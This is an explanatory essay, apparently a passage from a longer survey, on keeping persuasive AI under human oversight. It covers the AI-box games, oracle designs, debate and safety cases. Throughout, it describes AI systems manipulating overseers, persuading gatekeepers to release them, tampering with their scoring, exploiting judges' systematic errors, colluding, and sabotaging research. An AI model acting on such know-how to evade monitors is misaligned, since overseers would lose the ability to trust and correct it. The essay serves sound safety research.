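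Fantl starts from the claim that people can know something is true even when they can't find a flaw in an argument against it. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and most people who can't say where he went wrong still know that things move. Fantl also holds that people should act on what they know, so someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it. Someone who knows that a conclusion is false may therefore know that the argument for it is misleading, which gives them a decisive reason not to let it change their mind.

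This is close to what philosophers call the dogmatism paradox, associated with Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman. If I know that something is true, I know that any evidence against it is misleading, so I seem entitled to ignore all such evidence in advance. Many people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. Fantl accepts the conclusion in some cases, including controversial questions such as who shot John F. Kennedy.

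He also thinks that lacking expertise can help someone know that an argument is misleading. An amateur should expect to meet false arguments whose flaws she can't find, so she learns little from meeting one. An expert who can't find the flaw has more reason to worry. The amateur is in the bottom row of the table, and the expert is nearer the top.

How much of this applies to overseers depends on what they know beforehand. Fantl says that his advice is complete only for someone who can tell whether she has knowledge. The engineer doesn't know that the plan for the payment system is bad, which is why she is considering it. His argument applies better when the agent asks for something she already has firm grounds to refuse, such as permission to switch off the log of its actions.

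A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes what Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* says about amateurs. Suppose a novice and an expert both know something, and neither can find a flaw in the same counterargument. The expert may lose her knowledge, because her failure to find a flaw is more surprising. On Fantl's account the novice would keep hers, even after seeing the expert give up the belief, which the reviewer thinks can't be right. According to the review, the novice can usually keep her knowledge because she knows that most experts do see through the argument. Inexperience also counts against her original belief, because if clever arguments in the field can easily fool her, the ones that led her to that belief may have fooled her too.

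That seems the stronger position, and it resembles what Alexander did when he deferred to the professors. It implies that an overseer can most safely ignore an AI's argument when competent people have examined the same question independently. Often nobody has, and then the engineer's 30% could be as unreliable as her reaction to the warning.

A person can also read an argument while determined not to let it change her mind. Fantl is wary of doing this in conversation, because you must either deceive the other person or admit that your mind is closed, which makes them stop listening. McCormick (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that such conversations can be fruitful. Most of Fantl's worries concern how one person treats another, and they matter less when the engineer is searching a document for facts to check. But she may not be able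 to keep her mind closed while she reads. The people who changed their views after talking with a persuasive chatbot did so even though they knew it was meant to persuade them.

### Persuasive systems that are not truthful

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends the argument to readers in general. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and says that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues have already found AI to be more persuasive than elite debaters, though not yet by an enormous margin.

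The paper predicts that these systems will cause "pervasive undercutting defeat". In philosophy, an undercutting defeater is a fact that removes your reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is. Likewise, once persuasive AI arguments are everywhere and you learn that false ones are as convincing as true ones, even the sound ones no longer give you a reason to believe their conclusions.

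If readers can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote an argument, they have to treat a colleague's convincing memo with the same suspicion as AI writing. Experts may have the most to lose. When a mathematician or an epidemiologist finds an argument in her own field convincing, that is usually fair evidence that it is right, and this is how unusual but correct ideas spread. If AI systems can convince experts of anything, those experts will have as much reason as Alexander to stop listening, and research could slow down.

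An AI can mislead its overseers without having bad aims, because graders can reward whatever convinces them. This is harder to fix in ethics than in mathematics, where a proof-checker can catch a persuasive mistake. If professional philosophers graded a model's moral arguments, it might develop a convincing but badly mistaken theory even though everyone involved meant well. A developer could try to prevent this by penalising the model whenever graders praise a provably wrong answer. That requires questions with provable answers, and it is unclear whether the training would carry over to questions without them.

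The engineer can therefore conclude less from evidence of the agent's good intentions than she might hope. Even an honest agent could put her in the bottom row of the table if its training rewarded convincing explanations.

### What refusal costs

The obvious objection is that people who refuse to listen keep whatever mistakes they already have. The review of Fantl's book illustrates this with historians testifying on television that George Washington was not the first US president. Fantl grants that if you heard a large number of them say so, you would no longer know that he was, and so couldn't ignore them. But if you know now that he was, Fantl's principle seems to imply that you should change the channel before they speak. The review calls this approach of getting knowledge and then hiding "ostrich epistemology".

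Alexander concedes much of this. He grants that someone who grew up among astrologers and rejects everything that sounds weird will reject the claim that astrology doesn't work. He also read *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, which made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong, and had no way to tell whether its author was another Velikovsky. He thinks only people without his habit can discover that a basic belief is wrong and publicize this enough for others to consider it.

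One of Alexander's readers, komponisto, argued that ordinary people already ignore too many arguments, and was willing to see more people believe in quack medicine if reasoning improved overall. Alexander, who like komponisto had no data, expected many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person whose thinking improved.

The same thing can happen with the encryption warnings. Suppose 70% of the warnings are true, not 30% as the engineer believes. Acting on every warning without reading the argument would then score +0.40 on average, but she acts on none of them, so she never discovers her mistake. A company could protect itself by having its own staff investigate a few randomly chosen warnings from scratch. The staff could then estimate how often the warnings are true without having to judge the agent's arguments.

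When a capable adviser turns out to be right, people who ignored it suffer the consequences and become readier to believe it next time, even if it is wrong. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an imagined scenario in which a politician once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. The politician concluded that it was best to listen when the AI pushes back.

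A commenter on the essay tentatively doubted that this would matter much until AI is superhuman at persuasion or decision-making. Until then, he expected AI systems to be like technical advisers, who tend to exaggerate the dangers in their own field. Politicians give such advisers some influence but only limited trust. If he is right, overseers may already have a workable habit between believing AI systems and refusing to listen to them.

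The arithmetic suggests that the penalty for refusing depends on how many of the AI's false warnings are convincing. If only 10% are, a company that ignores all warnings gives up 21.5 points per hundred warnings, which a rival gains by acting on the convincing ones. If 90% are, the rival loses 34.5 points. But competition favours the cautious company only once the rival feels those losses. Replacing good encryption software for no reason wastes money straight away, but if the replacement has a weakness that nobody exploits for three years, the rival will look faster and better run until then, and may have taken the cautious company's customers.

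## Allowing the AI only short or fixed answers

One early proposal for handling a dangerously capable AI was to run it on isolated hardware, with a single text channel to its makers, until they were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought the AI would talk them into releasing it. In 2002 he acted this out in separate games with two people who disagreed. He played the AI, and the other person played a gatekeeper who decided whether to release it. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours. If he failed, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. By Yudkowsky's account, the second did so after about four hours.

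Hal Finney, who followed the games on a mailing list, expected a superintelligence to be far more convincing than Yudkowsky. That follows if the gatekeepers gave way to arguments that would also work on someone guarding a real AI. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, or whether Yudkowsky won by some means that works only in a game, because the players published only the outcomes. Yudkowsky said he withheld the transcripts because he didn't want people to read them and decide that they would have held out. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars, and lost two of them, according to a passage quoted in the online encyclopaedia article *AI-box experiment*.

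The games also ruled out the defence discussed here. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote up after the second game, the gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and may not turn away, while the AI can write anything.

### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make equally gloomy assumptions about an *oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They suppose that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of the answers it could give would get it released. To rule out such answers, their "low-bandwidth oracle" can only pick one from a list of permissible answers that people write in advance.

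The engineer at the payments company could offer her agent eight options: keep the duplicate-charge service, repair it, adopt one of five replacements, or make no recommendation. She can study all eight before asking, so she learns from the agent only which one it picked. *Bandwidth* is the amount of information she receives, measured here in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers. Since n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ messages, a choice among eight options carries at most three bits.

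| What the overseer receives | Possible messages | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 |
| A whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 101 | 7 |
| Two words | 10⁸ | 27 |
| A reply of 55 words | 10²²⁰ | 731 |
| Thirty pages (12,000 words) | 10⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 159,000 |

The last three rows allow any sequence of words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Real English is more predictable and so carries less information, but the differences are still enormous. In the experiment that limited an AI to human message length and pace, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters, but each reply still had far more possible wordings than anyone could vet.

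One bit is enough to approve a disastrous plan, so the list protects the engineer only if she would accept every option on it or can check the one the agent picks. The list also excludes anything nobody thought to include, such as the nightly double charges on page 22 of the agent's report. She could recover some of this information by listing places to look, such as the payment records since March, the load test and the error logs, instead of decisions. Three bits would then point her to evidence she can examine without the agent's commentary. Armstrong later offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to oracles. He announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that a proposal to have a low-bandwidth oracle criticise plans had shared first prize in its category.

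The oracle also needs a reward. If it has to name the best-performing share on a list of n, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the eventual rank of its choice. With eight shares, choosing the best earns the oracle 1, the third-best about 0.71 and the worst 0. Some choices, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious measure of success. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke would fund the oracle's choice alongside a random one and reward the oracle for the difference in results. The engineer could likewise run the agent's chosen design and a random one side by side on test traffic.

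People act on the oracle's answer before anyone works out its reward, so it can gain by giving a self-fulfilling answer. If investors buy whichever share it names, that share will rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. "Which design fails least often in tests?" probably qualifies, but "Which design will the team prefer next month?" doesn't, because hearing the answer could change the team's preference.

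Short answers can also be dangerous in combination, even if each is safe alone. Suppose the company is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but its question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. It might ask two oracles for five bits each. But vetting the 32 messages available to each oracle does not cover the 1,024 combinations. "Switch off the old duplicate check" and "retry every failed payment automatically" may each be harmless, yet together they could charge thousands of customers twice. If both oracles would gain from a dangerous message, each can supply half of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the second question only after people have verified the first answer and settled its reward.

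### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design allows answers of any length and is meant to remove the AI's reason for influencing the reader. They call it a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Suppose the engineer asks how many hours the payment service will be offline in the next 30 days.

1. She fixes the question, the log that will settle it and the scoring formula.
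2. The oracle places its answer in a sealed store.
3. A random draw, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides whether an "erasure" occurs. Here the chance is 5%.
4. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the engineer read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. After 30 days a program compares it with the log and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

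Suppose the service, left alone, would be offline for 10 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. Reading "10" wouldn't change what the engineer does. If she read "72", she would schedule a three-day shutdown for repairs, and the prediction would be exactly right. The score is minus the square of the error, so a perfect score is 0.

| Answer | Ordinary oracle, scored when she reads | Counterfactual oracle, she reads (95%) | Counterfactual oracle, nobody reads (5%) | Counterfactual oracle, average |
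|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | −16 | 0 | −16 | −0.8 |
| 72 hours | 0 | 0 | −3,860 | −193 |

An ordinary oracle scores better by frightening her into the shutdown. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows more generally that standard scoring rules can reward manipulation when predictions affect the outcome, although they make honesty the best policy when predictions change nothing. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing her, because it scores zero in every episode where she reads its answer, whatever she then does, and is graded only in episodes where she doesn't see it. For the same reason, it gains nothing by persuading her to let it out.

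Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones. For this company, 10.5 was the only prediction that would have matched the profit after people read it.

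The engineer therefore gets an answer that is accurate for a world in which she never received it. That is what she wants from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to make the prediction wrong by acting on it.

The design is much less useful for judging a plan. A program must be able to score the answer against a source that people chose beforehand, which works for hours offline but not for "Is this plan sound?" or "What have I overlooked?" Even a question with a measurable answer may be impractical. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, Armstrong and O'Rourke note, the answer is informative only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. To ask whether the new service would catch more double charges, the engineer's company would have to install it, without advice, one time in twenty. It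 could accept that risk with a service it can switch back within a minute, but not with a change that could ruin the company. There is also a one-in-twenty chance that nobody sees the warning when the oracle predicts a disaster. The company could make erasures rarer, but the oracle would then learn more slowly, because it learns only from erasures.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. The company would not have to carry out real erasures if its developers could build an AI that plans with such a model.

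Another way around the limits is to have the oracle predict human work. The engineer could ask what three of her colleagues would write after studying the plan for a month. If the oracle's answer is erased, the colleagues do the work and a program measures how closely the oracle's text resembles theirs. Suggestions of this kind won Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, the contest's prize for questions to a counterfactual oracle. The engineer would again be reading pages of argument, including any mistakes her colleagues would make, but the oracle's reward would depend on matching their work rather than on convincing her.

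Armstrong gave another prize for identifying a flaw that appears when several oracles predict overlapping periods. After an erasure, the colleagues might consult their own oracle, whose prediction reaches further ahead and depends on yet another oracle. A hostile AI that emerges years later could then write a message that passes back along the chain to the present. For a related reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. A company can follow that rule but can't make its competitors do so.

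Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that both of their designs are safe and useful. Dai disputes this in a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The reward determines which answers score best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that aims only to answer accurately in the current episode. In the discussion below the post, Dai compares a system that tries to predict accurately with one that tries to get a good score recorded. The two would behave the same way until the second found a chance to tamper with the scoring.

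### Asking where each option leads

An overseer usually wants to compare options, and an AI can steer that comparison with numbers alone. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example that can be applied to the engineer. Suppose she wants a month without outages, and repairing the old service would give her a 50% chance of that, while replacing it would give her 25%. The AI's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports both chances honestly, she repairs the service and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that repair has only a 20% chance, she replaces the service and its expected score rises to −0.56. The AI gains by steering her toward the worse option because the result of that option is easier to predict.

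Hudson's remedy is to ask two AIs and score each on its own accuracy minus the other's. An AI then gains nothing by steering the engineer toward a predictable outcome, because its rival's accuracy rises too. For each option, the engineer believes the more favourable prediction. If one AI says 20% for repair and the other honestly says 50%, she repairs the service, and the dishonest AI finishes 0.22 points behind on average.

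Hudson proves that she will choose the best option in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither AI could do better by changing its predictions. This scoring needs no erasures, and the two AIs never exchange arguments. The proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities. In simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained under this scoring became more accurate about all the actions. Models trained on accuracy alone learned to steer the decision and became worse at predicting the actions' results in general.

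### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its developers would train it on a fixed body of data and never use the effects of its answers as feedback, even to choose between versions of it. The data would distinguish "the author wrote that the service is reliable" from "the service is reliable", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. A guardrail would withhold an answer if, by the predictor's own estimate, releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

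The safety argument concerns harms that require many coordinated wrong answers. Very few of the predictors that training could produce would give such a set of answers, and nothing in the training rewards them for it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. To take made-up figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but don't measure them, and their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or hostile questions. They also haven't built the program that would sort the data.

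A percentage carries at most seven bits of information, but the system can also return the intermediate statements that led to it. These would help the engineer check the answer, but they would also give her an argument to read. During training, the predictor is penalized if the probabilities it gives to these statements are inconsistent with each other, so the explanation is only as trustworthy as that training.

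### Splitting the question

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed *security amplification* as a way to evaluate a long argument without anyone reading all of it. It organises people, or copies of an AI, into a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members. The group splits a large question until each member sees a piece too small to contain an "attack", Christiano's word for any text, such as an unreasonably persuasive argument, that would make its reader stop being honest and helpful.

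His procedure is called meta-execution. Each worker receives a short message containing pointers to other messages that she hasn't read. For the engineer's thirty pages, one message might be "Does [A] follow from [B] and [C]?" The worker can open a pointer, ask another worker about it, or reply. She might ask whether [B] is a measurement, and a colleague might ask someone else whether [B] covers the busiest hour of the day. Workers pass short answers back up until the group has a verdict. A worker who may receive only messages from a limited set is a *low-bandwidth overseer*. Her employer could in principle record her response to every message in the set and replace her with a table.

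Workers eventually reach pieces that they can't usefully split any further. The scheme is secure only if the simplest attack on a person is more complex than any of these pieces. If it is, the group will split any question complex enough to contain an attack before a single person reads all of it. An attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on one person, and an attack on a group of groups more complex still.

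Christiano defines a question's complexity as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that an imaginary person thinking up questions at random and without malice would produce it. A one-in-a-thousand question therefore has about 10 bits. Half the time, this person picks a random question and takes one of its pieces. If every question has 16 pieces, each piece is at least 1/32 as likely as all the questions containing it put together. A piece is therefore simpler than the question it came from as long as that question accounts for less than 1/32 of the total, which means the piece leaves out more than about five bits of information about its origin. "Did the test cover the busiest hour?" could come from thousands of plans, so it easily meets this condition. Christiano expected a better definition to replace this one.

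He also guessed how small the pieces must be. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where attacks would begin between those numbers. A limit of 10⁸ questions lets a worker receive about 27 bits, or two words from the 10,000-word vocabulary, and a limit of 10³⁰ allows about 100 bits, or a little over seven words.

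The smaller number has the advantage that people could test it, which would be impossible for 10³⁰. Christiano estimated that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. If they aimed for dangerous questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would with random ones. A year of their work would then equal trying between 20 million and 2 billion random questions.

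Breaking an argument into small pieces doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, because the group still has to decide whether the argument works. Christiano hoped that the group could catch misleading arguments by examining its own reasoning. Once some workers are convinced, others look at a bare description of the steps that convinced them and ask whether those steps should have been convincing. Some arguments might pass this check at every level, but he found it hard to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure that it would deserve to be called misleading. Selective evidence seems a likely example, though, because the workers could check every step in the agent's report without learning what it leaves out.

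### What splitting loses

People can apply some kinds of knowledge only when they see the whole question. Dai gave the example of a translator, who relies on a feel for both languages that she can't put into words and needs the complete sentence to use it. If each worker sees only a fragment, the translation gets worse, and if the fragments are small enough, the group may have to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, but hoped the group could still reason its way to good answers and learn to use outside experts safely.

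Dai replied that the loss would also make the group less helpful. People draw on similar unspoken knowledge to work out what a request means, and to notice when carrying it out literally would be unwelcome. Workers who see only fragments would take instructions too literally without realising it, but giving them larger pieces would expose them to persuasion again. Similarly, the engineer may sense that a plan is wrong for her company only when she sees the budget, the timetable and the design together.

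A group of well-meaning workers can also do harm that none of them intended. In one of Christiano's examples, one worker asks what the user wants and gets a rough description of the user's values. Another asks which action is best according to those values. Both questions look innocent, but the group is now treating an approximation as exact, and the best action by that standard might include preventing the user from correcting it. Unlike the two oracles with five bits each, none of the workers has anything to gain from a dangerous message. Christiano would have the second worker ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user. But the workers have to know in advance which innocent-looking questions to avoid.

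Yudkowsky's objection was broader. In a summary published by MIRI, the research institute he works for, he wrote that he could see no concrete version of Christiano's overall approach in which all the parts would work at once. Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

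The trials Christiano reported were informal. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more optimistic about splitting up arguments but left him unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming soon. He also played three rounds of a game in which two players disagreed about what an image showed, and the judge couldn't see the image. The players backed up their claims with simpler and simpler ones, from "it's a cat" to the angle of an ear, until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily. As in debates that reveal only part of an answer, the judge needs very little bandwidth, but in this game the judge relies on an opponent to find the pixel that matters.

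## Debate between AIs and what it assumes about the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turn the idea behind Christiano's image game into a method for training AI systems. Their game has five steps:

1. Two AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
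5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts each AI to win more often.

Neither AI has to defend a falsehood. Both may give the same answer, and an AI that doesn't know may say so if it can defend that answer against the other. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an AI that lies will usually lose, and training should push both AIs toward true answers, argued as convincingly as possible. Irving and his co-authors say that experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

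Debate is mainly a way to grade an AI during training. After training, the AI can state its answer without an opponent or a judge. The engineer at the payments company might therefore never read a debate, but she would depend on the people who judged the debates during training.

Irving and colleagues are uneasy about training AI systems to be as convincing as possible, but they argue that ordinary training can already teach an AI to fool whatever scores it. They also consider rewarding both AIs for appearing honest, but the two could then agree on consistent lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

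### Following a single line of argument

The complete case for an answer is a tree of points, objections and replies, usually far too large to read. A debate follows only one branch. An AI that drops its point and switches to another concedes, so each AI has to choose the branch it can best defend.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the engineer's work. One AI writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

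The same approach works for counting. Suppose the engineer's agent reports 312 double charges among 1,048,576 payments, and its opponent says the number is wrong. The agent must say how many fall in each half of the list, and the opponent picks the half it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after 20 divisions, one payment is left. The engineer only has to check that the two counts add up to the total at each division, then look up the last payment. Irving and colleagues describe this method for counting prime numbers.

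In theory, a judge who reads one AI's argument can settle questions whose answers come with a proof short enough for her to check. With two perfect debaters, she could settle any question that a computer could answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that she would also need to see very little of the debate. One AI writes out every step of a computation, and the other gives the position of a step it says is wrong. For about a million simple steps, that position takes 20 bits. The judge then reads the step's result and its two inputs, which takes three more bits, so she reads 23 bits in total, less than two words can carry.

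Irving and colleagues also describe a variant for answers that are too long to read, such as a 100-page summary of an economic policy. Each AI commits to a whole document, and the two then reveal only small parts of either one. If one document would have bad consequences, the other AI can warn the judge while most of it stays hidden. If an opposing AI pointed out that the load test leaves out the busiest hour, the engineer could read only the paragraph about that test on page 9 of her agent's thirty pages. This is a partial quarantine in which the AIs choose what she reads, and it works only if they can't forge the parts they reveal.

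Short statements are also meant to protect the judge from what Irving and colleagues call a "mind hack", a message that gets a person to do something dangerous. They think one short sentence is unlikely to be enough. An AI would need several, and its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. This protection fails if the first successful attempt sets the AI free.

### A test with handwritten digits

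Language models in 2018 could not sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its lit pixels, chosen at random. Without a debate, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players saw the whole image. One named the true digit, the other committed to a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% on random pixels and 85.2% in debates.

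These pairs of figures are not strictly comparable. The judge chose among ten digits when working alone but between two in a debate, which is easier. On the other hand, the researchers let the liar try all nine false digits and counted the image as a loss if any succeeded.

When the liar could change its false digit during the game instead of committing to one, the honest player won much less often, taking only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel ones.

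The lies that still succeeded were mostly of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes had been spread more widely over the digits. Players could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest player could not show a dark patch where an 8 would have had a stroke. The players also chose their pixels by testing thousands of continuations on the judge, and the liar's search found the judge's weak spots.

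### How good the judge must be

Debate can work with a judge who makes mistakes and couldn't answer the question alone. Irving and colleagues argue that if the judge's competence is above some threshold, the quality of the answers depends mainly on the AIs, but that below it an AI may do better by misleading the judge. They don't know whether people are above that threshold.

The kind of mistakes a judge makes matters as well as the number. A *systematic error* is one that judges make predictably, so a debater can learn to exploit it. Suppose a judge gets 5% of all possible disputes wrong. If the mistakes are random, a liar wins about one debate in twenty, and honesty is the better strategy. But if the judge always goes wrong on the same few subjects, an AI that learns to steer debates toward them could win most of the time. The judge's error rate on randomly chosen disputes would be 5% in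 both cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts a similar problem with research done by AI, where optimisation would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The weakness that most concerned Irving and colleagues is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic. Suppose the engineer is sure that the old payment service is unreliable, and one AI opens by falsely claiming that it is. The other AI's reply may rest on premises that both AIs accept but she doesn't, and if the debate follows only one branch, that AI may never get to defend them.

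They list five possible remedies. A developer could take a majority vote of several judges, or give more weight to people who judge better. It could change the conditions or the instructions, since people score higher on some science tests when asked what is known instead of what they believe. It could also find out which questions people judge poorly and not rely on debates about them, or train the judges.

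Voting helps only against mistakes that judges make independently. If each judge has a 30% chance of being wrong, a majority of eleven is wrong about 8% of the time. But if a false statement appeals to a prejudice that misleads each judge 70% of the time, a majority of eleven is wrong about 92% of the time, which is worse than relying on one judge.

The debaters will also try to change the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues expect this to help if reducing belief bias is easier than increasing it, and to do harm otherwise.

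Judges must also accept the unfamiliar rule that an AI making several points should lose if its opponent refutes one of them. Otherwise, a judge who sees a single branch of the debate could infer little about the whole tree of possible arguments. A judge might be tempted to keep believing an emotionally powerful point after the AI has lost on a duller one.

Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate some errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a version in which an AI with unlimited computing power can win only if its argument would survive errors in a fraction ε of the human judgments. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions put to people have no known correct answer.

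### A safety case that depends on the judge

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in a closed datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

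The developer would have to defend four claims: that training has made the AI good at debate, that an AI good at debate is mostly honest, that further training keeps it honest during deployment, and that its remaining errors are acceptable in that setting.

The link between debating well and being honest depends on the judge. People don't have time to judge every debate, so a model that imitates their judgments would judge most of them. The developer therefore has to show that people's judgments have limited systematic error about the facts, and that the model has limited systematic error in imitating those judgments. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

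Trial debates could provide evidence of how well people judge, especially in subjects such as mathematics where the right answer is known. But people who judge mathematics well may do worse on questions nobody can check, and may have biases that nobody has thought to test for. The judge model, instead of imitating people faithfully, could deliberately misrepresent what they would say, perhaps colluding with the AI it is judging. It is also unclear how small the errors must be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

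Before anyone uses the finished paper, it would have to pass several debates on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues concede that the paper could still contain claims that are true but subtly misleading, and that over a long period these could amount to sabotage. To reduce the risk, they would also hold debates about the AI's individual research steps and reset the datacentre after each paper.

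The load test on page 9 could go unchallenged in the same way. If the debate is about whether the page is accurate, the missing hour gives the opponent nothing to refute. The opponent would have a winning point if the debate were about whether the page leaves out anything that would change the engineer's decision, but that is much harder to judge.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

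### Flaws that neither AI can find

The central claim also fails if the honest AI knows that its opponent's argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. For example, a quick test can show whether a 600-digit number is prime. Suppose the test shows that a number isn't prime, but a dishonest AI argues that it is. The dishonest AI divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and says that neither range contains an actual factor. At least one of these two statements must be false, but working out which could require more computing power than anyone has. The honest AI can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest AI could say the same about any long, sound argument.

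Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and note that it arose by itself in earlier debate experiments. Checking steps at random helps little, because if one step in a thousand is false, 100 random checks will miss it about 90% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer is *prover-estimator debate*, which gives the two AIs different jobs. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator only gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the estimator can tell that the argument is flawed but can't find the flaw, it can lower its estimates generally. The prover then has to show that a particular estimate is mistaken, and if neither AI can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. They prove that an honest estimator can on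 average beat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

However, some sound arguments also lose. The proof that an honest prover can win requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten independent parts all being true. If each part has a 98% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance, but at 90% each it has only a 35% chance. If any seven of the ten parts were enough, the chance would be about 99% even at 90% each. An honest AI therefore has to find an argument with some redundancy, such as overlapping tests of the same code. If none exists, the judge rejects a true conclusion and loses whatever decisive information the argument contained.

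An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

### Correct verdicts and side information

Even when a debate produces the right verdict, the judge may have learned other things from it. Suppose the engineer's agent has to prove that the old service makes double charges, and it can do so with any one of hundreds of examples. If it always picks one from a week when a particular colleague was on duty, it wins honestly, but the engineer may still think less of her colleague afterward.

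Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this freedom to choose among winning arguments. Their own example is an AI that must show that a bridge is unsafe and picks the evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. They write the AI's goal as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is its success at some hidden aim, and λ is how much it cares about that aim. If only one argument could win, the AI would have to choose between the two goals. When many can win, it can pick the one that does most for Ψ at no cost to Φ.

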